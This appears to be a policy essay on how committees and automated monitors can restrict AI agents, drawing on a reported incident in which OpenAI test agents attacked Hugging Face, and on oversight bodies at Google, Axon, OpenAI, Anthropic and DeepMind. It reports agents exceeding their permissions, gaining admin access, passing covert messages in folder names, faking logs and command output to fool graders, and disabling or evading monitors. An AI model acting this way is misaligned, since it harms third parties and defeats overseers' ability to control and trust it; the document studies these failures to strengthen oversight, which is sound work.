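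The existing system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to respond. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone met these time limits, which is longer than the Knight Capital failure lasted. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

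One objection to automatic stops is that they will often be wrong. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 runs a day, one of which is dangerous. If it catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly stops 0.1% of safe ones, it will make about ten false stops a day, and only about one stop in twelve will be correct. Staff who see this many false alarms may begin to dismiss all alarms, including the correct ones.

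Ten false stops in 10,000 runs interrupt only 0.1% of the work if the monitor stops just the run it flagged. For research tests, that is a small disruption in exchange for catching most of the dangerous runs. In a hospital, even a brief stop could injure someone, so the monitor should automatically restrict the system or switch to a fallback instead. In both cases, the committee can review the interventions afterwards and adjust the monitor if too many were mistaken.

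The objection that somebody can switch the monitor off is harder to answer. Casar asked OpenAI about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, and wrote that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied them. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the hack. Agents may also attack a monitor. According to Casar, investigators found that agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs, and on 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters.

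The best reply is to apply the default rule to the monitor, so that the system can run only while it receives a regular signal from a working monitor. Disconnecting the monitor would then stop the system, and staff who wanted to run without it would have to ask the committee to lift a restriction, which takes the larger number of votes. The stop mechanism also has to be on machines that the agent cannot reach. OpenAI plans regular automated checks that its controls still work, which would help reveal a monitor that had failed unnoticed.

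This protects against a missing monitor but not against one that fails to detect the danger. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it reached that conclusion after an investigation in which it had improved its monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour involved, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch an attack that looks different. A committee that reviews only the automatic stops will not learn of dangers the monitor missed, so it should also ask staff to report problems they found in other ways.

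## Who sits on the committee and what they can know

In the voting examples, each member recognised a dangerous system 60% of the time. In a real committee, that figure would depend on who the members are, whether they can safely speak up and what information they get.

### Choices in setting up a committee

A company that sets up an ethics board to promote its own ethical behaviour has to decide what the board does, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it has. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the options in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They don't think one design suits every company, and they see the board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates other people's work.

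A committee could have up to six responsibilities: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. A committee with only one of these can miss problems elsewhere. For example, if it reviews only releases, it has no say over a model that staff are already using. But a part-time committee with all six would probably do some of them badly. Reviewing risk management takes a lot of time, and Schuett and colleagues expect most members to lack the specialised skill for it. Other teams may also assess risks less thoroughly if they think the committee is doing it for them.

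An internal committee consists of the company's own employees. They know how the company works and whom to ask, but senior managers can disband the committee at any time, and a member who argues for an expensive restriction may suffer for it at work. An external committee is a separate legal entity under contract with the company. It can be more independent, its decisions can legally bind the company, and it could build up experience by serving several companies. However, it takes longer to find out what is happening inside the company, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one. The worst legal consequence of breaking the contract is liability under it, and a company that fears losing its lead to a rival might decide to pay.

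Choices about members and money can go wrong in either direction. Most of these problems come from Schuett and colleagues:

| Choice | Problem at one extreme | Problem at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Size | With very few members, one conflict of interest can decide the outcome. | With very many, qualified people are hard to find and agreement takes longer. |
| Appointment | If the company picks everyone, it can steer the committee over time. | If members pick all their successors, they may choose people who think as they do. |
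| Removal | The company can dismiss a member over an unwelcome decision. | Nobody can dismiss a member who breaks the committee's rules. |
| Time | An hour or two a week is too little for a complicated case. | Full-time work rules out most qualified people, who have other jobs. |
| Pay | Unpaid members can't give much time. | Members who depend on a large salary have a reason to keep the company happy. |
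| Budget | Without money, the committee can't hire anyone to check what it hears. | If the company supplies all the money directly, it can use the money as leverage. |

Most boards have 10 to 20 members. A separate formation committee can choose the first members, who then choose their successors. The rules can allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for how a member decided a case. The company can pay several years' funding into a trust in advance, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, so that it can't cut the budget after an unwelcome decision.

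Schuett and colleagues point out that a committee cannot respond properly to an emergency if it can meet only when the company asks.

### Google's council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight experts to advise it on difficult subjects such as face recognition. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, promised four meetings that year and planned to publish a report. The members included a privacy researcher, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a company that works on drones and automation, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

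Complaints about James began at once, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). On 30 March the privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, said he had declined the invitation. The next day Google employees started a petition against one of the council's members, according to Time. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

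In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019), a member of the committee, writes that Google told her it wanted people who knew things it did not, came from varied backgrounds, would say exactly what they thought, and would still listen and change their minds. Those are good criteria for a discussion, but none of them concerns whether Google's employees would accept the members. That acceptance matters because a committee needs employees to answer its questions.

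The council's first task would have been useful. According to Bryson, the members were going to spend a whole day testing a face recognition policy that Google had drafted. The people she had spoken to at Google seemed deeply worried about what the technology could do, so at least some of them wanted outside criticism.

A formation committee that talked to employees before the announcement might have found out about the objections in time. But it shouldn't have had to give employees a veto over who was appointed. An oversight committee may have to restrict tools that employees like using, and it could hardly do that if employees had approved only members who shared their views.

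Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, put more of the blame on how Google set the council up. The members were unpaid and would have met four times a year. It was unclear which projects they would monitor, who they would report to and which executive would act on their advice. This may explain why few people inside Google had a reason to defend the council. But fixing its powers alone would not have saved it, because a more powerful council with the same members would probably have provoked at least as much protest.

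The proposed remedy is a committee that must approve every AI project, chaired by a senior executive, ideally the chief risk officer. Such a committee would have much more influence than Google's council, but its chair's pay and career would depend on the company.

### Axon's board

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts for about three years. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members say they persuaded Axon to keep face recognition out of its products, withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and support laws on number-plate readers. The board had no binding power, and Axon sometimes rejected its advice.

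In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser weapon for drones and robots. The members considered a narrow pilot in which police would use the weapon only where it might replace a gun. They also worked out safeguards in case Axon went ahead against their advice. According to the Policing Project, these included never releasing a drone with an autonomous weapon, requiring officers to try to calm the situation, and requiring police forces to get legislators' approval. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot because most members doubted that police forces would enforce the safeguards.

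A week after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a different and much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other possible targets of mass shootings, and to surround those places with cameras that streamed live video. The board had never evaluated this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required (interview in The Markup, *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June.

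Smith replied that it was unfortunate that the nine ethics board members had resigned before Axon could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Axon halted the project, but by January 2023 it was promoting armed drones again at its own conference.

The members resigned because Axon had not consulted them, although they had accepted that it could reject their advice. The duty to consult them was not enforced, since nobody had the job of delaying the announcement until the board had seen the plan. A default rule could have fixed this without giving the board a veto. For example, Axon could have agreed to wait 60 days after telling the board about a new use of a weapon before going ahead with it, whatever the board advised.

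Resigning was the members' strongest option, and it seems to have delayed the drones. But a member can resign only once, and then loses access to the company. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that look for the faces of about 7,000 people on watch lists. Friedman's board had concluded in 2019 that face recognition was too unreliable for police cameras. Now he had to use an Associated Press story, published by Sentinel Colorado, to ask Axon to disclose its evaluations. Smith says the technology has become much more accurate and that the trial is early research.

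Axon held back from face recognition for about six years after its board advised it to, even though the advice wasn't binding. The advice wasn't the only reason, because public opposition had also pushed Axon and larger technology companies to pause. Advice seems to work best when the company has other reasons to follow it.

### Expertise and independence

The people who understand an AI system best often work for the company that made it. They know which test results are flukes, which logs exist and what the software permits. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in the names of folders they created on the server that supplied software packages. They needed only permission to install packages. An outside committee member who saw "may install packages" in a list of permissions would have had no reason to ask whether it let agents talk to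 one another.

Those same people have a lot to lose from a restriction. The company pays them, they may own its shares, and they work beside the people whose project the committee might interrupt. Even an honest engineer who owns shares can find the reassuring explanation of an odd result more convincing than the alarming one.

People outside the company also have conflicts of interest. Employees of a rival may understand the technology just as well, but their employer gains if the committee restricts the system. Former employees may still own shares, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Academics may hope for research money or access to models.

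An organisation can depend on a company it investigates even if it refuses payment. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face hack, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. Its need for cooperation probably mattered more. The investigators write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less need to worry about being invited back.

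A calculation shows how a committee might use an expert who has a conflict of interest. The outside member from the voting examples recognises a danger 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 20% of the time. Suppose a company engineer does better, at 80% and 10%. But the engineer owns shares and, when worried, speaks up only half the time. The engineer therefore objects to 40% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. If the committee starts from a 1% probability of danger, each member's reaction changes it as follows:

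| Member | Probability of danger if the member objects | Probability if the member does not |
|---|---|---|
| Outside member | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Engineer who always speaks up | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Engineer who speaks up half the time | 7.5% | 0.6% |

The shares make the engineer's silence less informative than an outsider's, but an objection is just as informative because the shares give the engineer no reason to invent a danger. The hypothetical coding agent was worth restricting if the probability of danger was above 0.375%. The committee could leave it alone if an engineer without shares raised no objection, but should still restrict it if the silent engineer owned shares. The result would change if some engineers objected for other reasons, such as a quarrel with the team that built the agent.

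A committee should hear from insiders but be careful about letting them decide. Schuett and colleagues note that a committee can invite non-members, such as a safety engineer who explains a test result, and can give an outside expert a vote on a single question. They also say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain. But if all the experts have conflicts, the remaining voters may not understand the case. One solution is to have the insiders present the evidence, answer questions and then leave the room, and to have an expert whom the committee pays check what they said.

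Directors may take senior committee members more seriously, which helps a committee that can only advise. But according to Schuett and colleagues, junior people often do the actual work, so a committee of well-known people could be influential and still know little about the system it oversees.

### What reaches the committee

External committees have to rely on public information and whatever the company shares. The company may withhold or misrepresent information, deliberately or not, and it may send information late or bury it in a long document. Employees' reports, by contrast, can be too negative. Schuett and colleagues expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside reviewers, and they advise committees to compare several sources.

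AI makes this harder because it produces so much text. In the Hugging Face incident, the record of a single agent's work often ran to many millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators had about 1,300 such records. Someone has to summarise this much material, and increasingly another AI system does it.

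A committee that relies on a summary can catch only the dangers the summary includes. Suppose an AI system writes the summary and includes a real danger 70% of the time. The five-member committee that caught 68% of dangers with a three-vote rule would then catch about 48%. A one-vote rule would catch 69%, and adding members would not raise the figure above 70%.

People may also handle the summary badly. Gaube and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that people who oversee AI can miss inaccurate outputs, fail to intervene effectively, or introduce errors and biases. They describe three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: people can take over when a system fails, they can spot its errors, or they can rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either alone. A committee that reads AI summaries needs to meet the last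 standard, because it will miss dangers if it believes every summary and lose most of its information if it distrusts them all.

A committee does have one advantage over someone who checks individual decisions. Gaube and colleagues point out that some problems, such as unfair treatment of a group, show up only across many decisions. A doctor who corrects one AI report at a time might never notice that the tool performs worse for some patients, but a committee that reviews a year of corrections together could.

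Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) proposes a stricter approach in which institutions should first prove that human oversight works. A committee could test itself by having an independent adviser plant known faults in the cases it reviews. If the members caught 12 of 20 planted faults, their estimated success rate would be 60%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either side of the estimate would take roughly 90 faults. Planting that many is easy when a clerk reviews thousands of benefit claims, but very hard when a committee hears 30 cases a year.

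Planted faults also resemble faults that somebody has already thought of, so a committee could do well on such a test and still miss something like the agents' message board. A company might also treat an unproven committee as a reason to have no committee and keep the system running anyway. Green's requirement protects people only if the system has to wait for the proof, and waiting has the same drawbacks as any other stop. For a committee that already exists, it would be more practical to publish its test results and let it decide less on its own if they are poor.

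### What outside investigators found about their own task

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how much a group's conclusions can depend on what it receives. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They had planned a single visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice. METR describes what they had each time:

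| Visit | Records of agents' work | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | They could not draw confident conclusions, partly because the full message board arrived late on the last day. |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | They understood the agents' reasoning better, but not how sophisticated their coordination was. |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They could reconstruct the agents' large joint projects, and they discovered that agents had faked parts of their records. |

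Between the second and third visits, a check showed the investigators that they were missing a lot. They took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written those 15, but could find only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the records held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After the third visit, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and they believed they had found the agent behind six more.

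OpenAI had picked the earlier records by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. That is a natural approach, but it mainly finds what the searcher already knows about. The later set came from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main board. From those records, the investigators learned that the attack had grown out of a much larger effort to cheat on a test, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

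A committee can copy the random check without much technical knowledge. It can ask how the records it receives were chosen, pick a few events from another source, and check whether the records include them.

The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI, and Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation" on X. The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents had also taken part in the attack. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. MINT Research's *Inside the 1,200-agent operation that attacked Hugging Face* also describes the analysts as overconfident.

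The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, labeled to look like a routine test. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A committee that read only these two reports might have mistaken the second for an independent check on the first.

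METR did not catch the model lying but says it cannot rule this out. It believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written better-calibrated reports, but says nobody could have done the work in the available time without AI. So a committee will have to use AI analysts and find ways to check them. One way is to use a model from a different developer, which had no part in the events but might share some of the same weaknesses.

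The records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had faked what a command did or returned. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small experiments meant to fool an automated grader, not people, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. If a committee had decided on 7 August whether to return these agents to work, it could have relied on their logs without knowing that the agents had learned to falsify them.

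OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's repairs would be enough, all of which a committee would need to know before lifting a restriction. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not public, though METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers.

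A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted a law giving investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American plane crashes. The day before it agreed to the terms, METR had published its own, longer list of what investigators need. The list includes running every model involved, seeing complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has argued that such access should not depend on a company's goodwill.

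In OpenAI's defence, it gave outsiders access while its own investigation was still going on, provided more data when they asked and made nine researchers available to them. Staff might speak less freely to an investigator who could compel them. Even so, a committee should settle its right to records when it is created, because during an incident the people negotiating over access have the most to lose from it.

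### What members need

Members need staff who work for them. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, did research, ran meetings and drafted reports for Axon's board. Because its staff were not Axon employees, they could keep working with the members who resigned, and they published a full account of the drone proposal more than seven months later (Policing Project 2023). A committee that restricts AI agents would also need engineers to run tests and search logs, and a budget of its own to hire them.

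Direct access means these engineers can open the logs and test the system without first asking the team that runs it. The logs have to be stored where the system can't change them, and the engineers should occasionally compare them with another source. The METR investigators did this when they estimated the times of agents' actions from indirect evidence, then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 of those actions. Wider access increases the risk that secrets will leak or that an attacker will steal a member's password. Reading the most sensitive records on the company's premises, as the investigators did, is slower but reduces that risk.

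Employees need a safe way to tell the committee what management has left out. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who finds a serious flaw and whose boss threatens to fire them for raising it. The engineer could go to the committee without leaking secrets, because its members work for the company or have a contract with it. The committee could then take the matter to the directors and help the engineer find legal advice. This works only if employees know about the committee and trust it, and if at least one member has experience of such cases. Schuett and colleagues warn that a committee that doesn't meet these conditions could easily make matters worse.

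An employee's report can be useful even when it takes no courage to send and no boss opposes it. In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. If any employee could have sent a simple form to a committee, the people who restarted the tests in July might have heard about it.

Oversight takes time. Google's council would have met for about four days a year. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, and each member received $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting. The three investigators at OpenAI spent a combined total of up to 18 working days at its offices, mostly to understand a single week, and did not have time to read everything their AI analysts had written.

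## What committees inside AI companies have done

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk rules would allow it. Its members are part-time board directors. Outsiders know about the committee's powers mostly from agreements that OpenAI made with two state attorneys general in 2025, and about how it has used them mostly from one witness in a lawsuit.

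### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee began as an advisory body. The board formed it in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards and send recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it. The other members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five senior technical employees, so the committee included people whose work it had to judge.

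In August 2024 OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, to the committee. A month later he became chair and Altman left. The committee also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2024) lists the other members as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

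Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of anything involving OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation announced no departures, so the committee probably has five members, as in the earlier voting examples.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

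The other members have closer ties to the business. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the board of the for-profit company, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation by appointing its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise nonprofits in their states, and they agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The following come from the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) and from the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI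 recapitalization* (2025):

- The committee belongs to the foundation and not to the corporation.
- Its chair may not be a director of the corporation, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive.
- A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would permit the release.
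- When the corporation's directors decide about safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The foundation must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority.

Within a year, the foundation also had to have a second director who was not on the corporation's board. Christiano's appointment seems to meet this requirement, since he is only a non-voting observer on that board.

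On paper, the committee can do more than veto releases. It oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, and an order to add safeguards could include restricting a model that is already running, such as by cutting off its internet access. But the contract is not public. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has also not explained what it counts as "safety and security", or released the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would need the committee's approval to use a new model inside the company.

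The chair's right to information is also limited. Kolter receives what the corporation's directors receive, so if managers don't tell the directors about a worrying alert, he may not hear of it either. The committee could learn of such alerts through its own staff. The California agreement requires the corporation to give the foundation the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if they disagree about how much. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff who help the committee oversee the corporation. The foundation could apparently get such staff by asking, but nearly all its directors also sit on the board of the corporation, which would have to pay for them.

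Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. But a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held back a release (Matt O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025).

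He answered in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and "many other times" had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

This is some evidence against Weissman's view. It also suggests that OpenAI's models have to wait for the committee by default before release, because otherwise a request for data couldn't delay them. That default gives managers a reason to send the committee what it wants. Kolter's testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why, so the two delays could have been serious confrontations or short postponements that everyone already wanted.

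### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI leaves most safety decisions to management under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for its most serious risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI last updated this policy in April 2025, before the agreements with the attorneys general.

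In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had got out of their test environment and into outside systems. Not For Private Gain recounts that the staff who handled the first alert, on 27 June, had advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

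In the same month, OpenAI restricted a model that it had let some staff use under close monitoring. The model could work for long periods on open-ended problems. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that it took actions its users had not authorised, which OpenAI's tests before the rollout had failed to predict. OpenAI stopped all internal use, studied the failures, wrote new tests based on them and then restored limited access. This is a good example of learning from a small, monitored deployment. It is not public whether the committee was involved.

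The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the word "disbanded". It told The Next Web that senior researchers lead the work on each subject and report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). According to both accounts, specialists in existing teams now handle the separate risks.

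There is a reasonable case for this change, because specialists who sit with the engineers can catch problems earlier, and warnings sent to a central team can pile up unread. But it probably makes a part-time committee's work harder. The committee used to have one team that could give it an overall view of a model's dangers, and now it has to put that view together from several people or rely on Jain.

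In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra after finding that the model might have "critical" abilities in cyberattack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration. OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

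OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards once a model reaches the critical level, but it left the details of those safeguards for a later update. OpenAI had still not written that update when Astra reached the critical level, so somebody had to work out the safeguards in a hurry.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it intended to release next. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the announcement. OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. An independent vote would have been most useful on the decision to restart, for the reasons given earlier about lifting restrictions, but there is no public sign that one took place.

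About four weeks later OpenAI paused again, stopping the training of its most advanced models until it was confident it had further safeguards. It had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

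On 28 September OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's researchers had raised concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), and Jain explained the decision in public. The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks. In *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (2026), Parks quotes the company as explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation. The committee could have forced this delay and may have asked for it, but the public account mentions only researchers and a manager.

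The same day, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was in public use by mid-November. The committee presumably reviewed the release, since its power is clearest over releases. The public doesn't know what the committee concluded or whether it attached conditions.

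In November, OpenAI made two announcements about models that are still inside the company. On the 16th, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work from within the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. On the 18th, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models now train without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

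Thirty-five seconds would have been fast enough for any step of the July attack. The delay in July happened because people did not realise they should give the order, which a faster switch would not fix.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest corporate investor, also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before either company put them into products. In the board's best-known case, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it found out. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

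The test seems to have done little harm. Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified in the Musk case, said the model itself was not a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She said it still mattered because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". That seems right, because if a company skips the review when the stakes are low and faces no consequences, its managers have less reason to expect trouble when they skip it later. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell also agreed that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

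A review can also fail because someone wrongly believes it isn't necessary. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. An executive who hears such a claim can check it with the lawyers. A simpler protection is for engineers to require the board's written approval before they switch a model on.

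### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives the main decisions to named executives. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that co-founder Jared Kaplan took in 2024, is responsible for carrying out its safety policy. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Outsiders know whom to hold responsible under this system, unlike with OpenAI's August decision, but both people who decide are senior managers of the company that wants to sell the model.

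The trust is meant to provide independence. It holds no shares for profit and appoints directors to Anthropic's board, where its appointees now have a majority. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call it "genuinely innovative" but criticise its near-total secrecy. The agreement that governs it is not public, the trustees serve terms of only one year, and shareholders can override it using powers that few people understand. Yoshino and Lemos sit on Meta's Oversight Board and naturally favour a similar institution, but their complaints are factual, and Anthropic could answer them by publishing the agreement.

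The trust can influence a decision about a running model only through the directors it has chosen. That could work well for a question that takes months to settle, such as whether the chief executive takes safety seriously enough, but it would be far too slow for an agent that is misbehaving today.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 makes these people more important because, without the old commitment to stop training at a certain threshold, somebody has to judge each case. Under Anthropic's rules at the time, changes to the policy needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first. The trustees could object to a change but could not directly block it.

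Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own senior staff. As it described them in April 2025, an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg analyses the risks of very capable AI and recommends safety measures. A Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviews research and projects against the company's principles. When a model reaches an early-warning threshold, councils like these review and approve the response plan.

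Unlike the outside council that Google dissolved in 2019, the new councils have real work and a place in the process, but they are not independent of the company. Outsiders have very little evidence of what the new councils have decided.

### Models at work before release

Most of these powers apply when a company is about to release a model. By then, its own staff may have been using it for weeks or months.

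OpenAI's two policies differ in how far they cover models that only staff can use. The Preparedness Framework covers them. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mainly covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal ones "in some cases", where the danger is that a model will get around the people overseeing it. (This is the OpenAI document quoted earlier for its definition of "loss of control", not Microsoft's.) The narrower policy is the one with legal force. OpenAI wrote it to serve as its framework under California law, and Not For Private Gain notes that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the framework it has adopted.

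OpenAI must show material changes to that framework to the Safety and Security Committee. This helps the committee keep track of the rules, but the committee doesn't learn from it what any particular model is currently doing.

| Body | Main power | Reach over internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Requiring safeguards and halting releases | Probably yes on paper, but its known interventions all concern releases |
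| Deployment Safety Board | Reviewing models before they go into products | None known |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Deciding on safeguards with the chief executive | Yes, because Anthropic's policy also deals with internal use |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appointing directors | Only through those directors |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Approving plans for models that reach a threshold | Since September 2025, large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities |

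The July incident is an example of this gap. The agents were taking a test, and nobody was asking to release them. A committee that normally considers a model at its final review would have had no occasion to discuss them, however strong its veto was.

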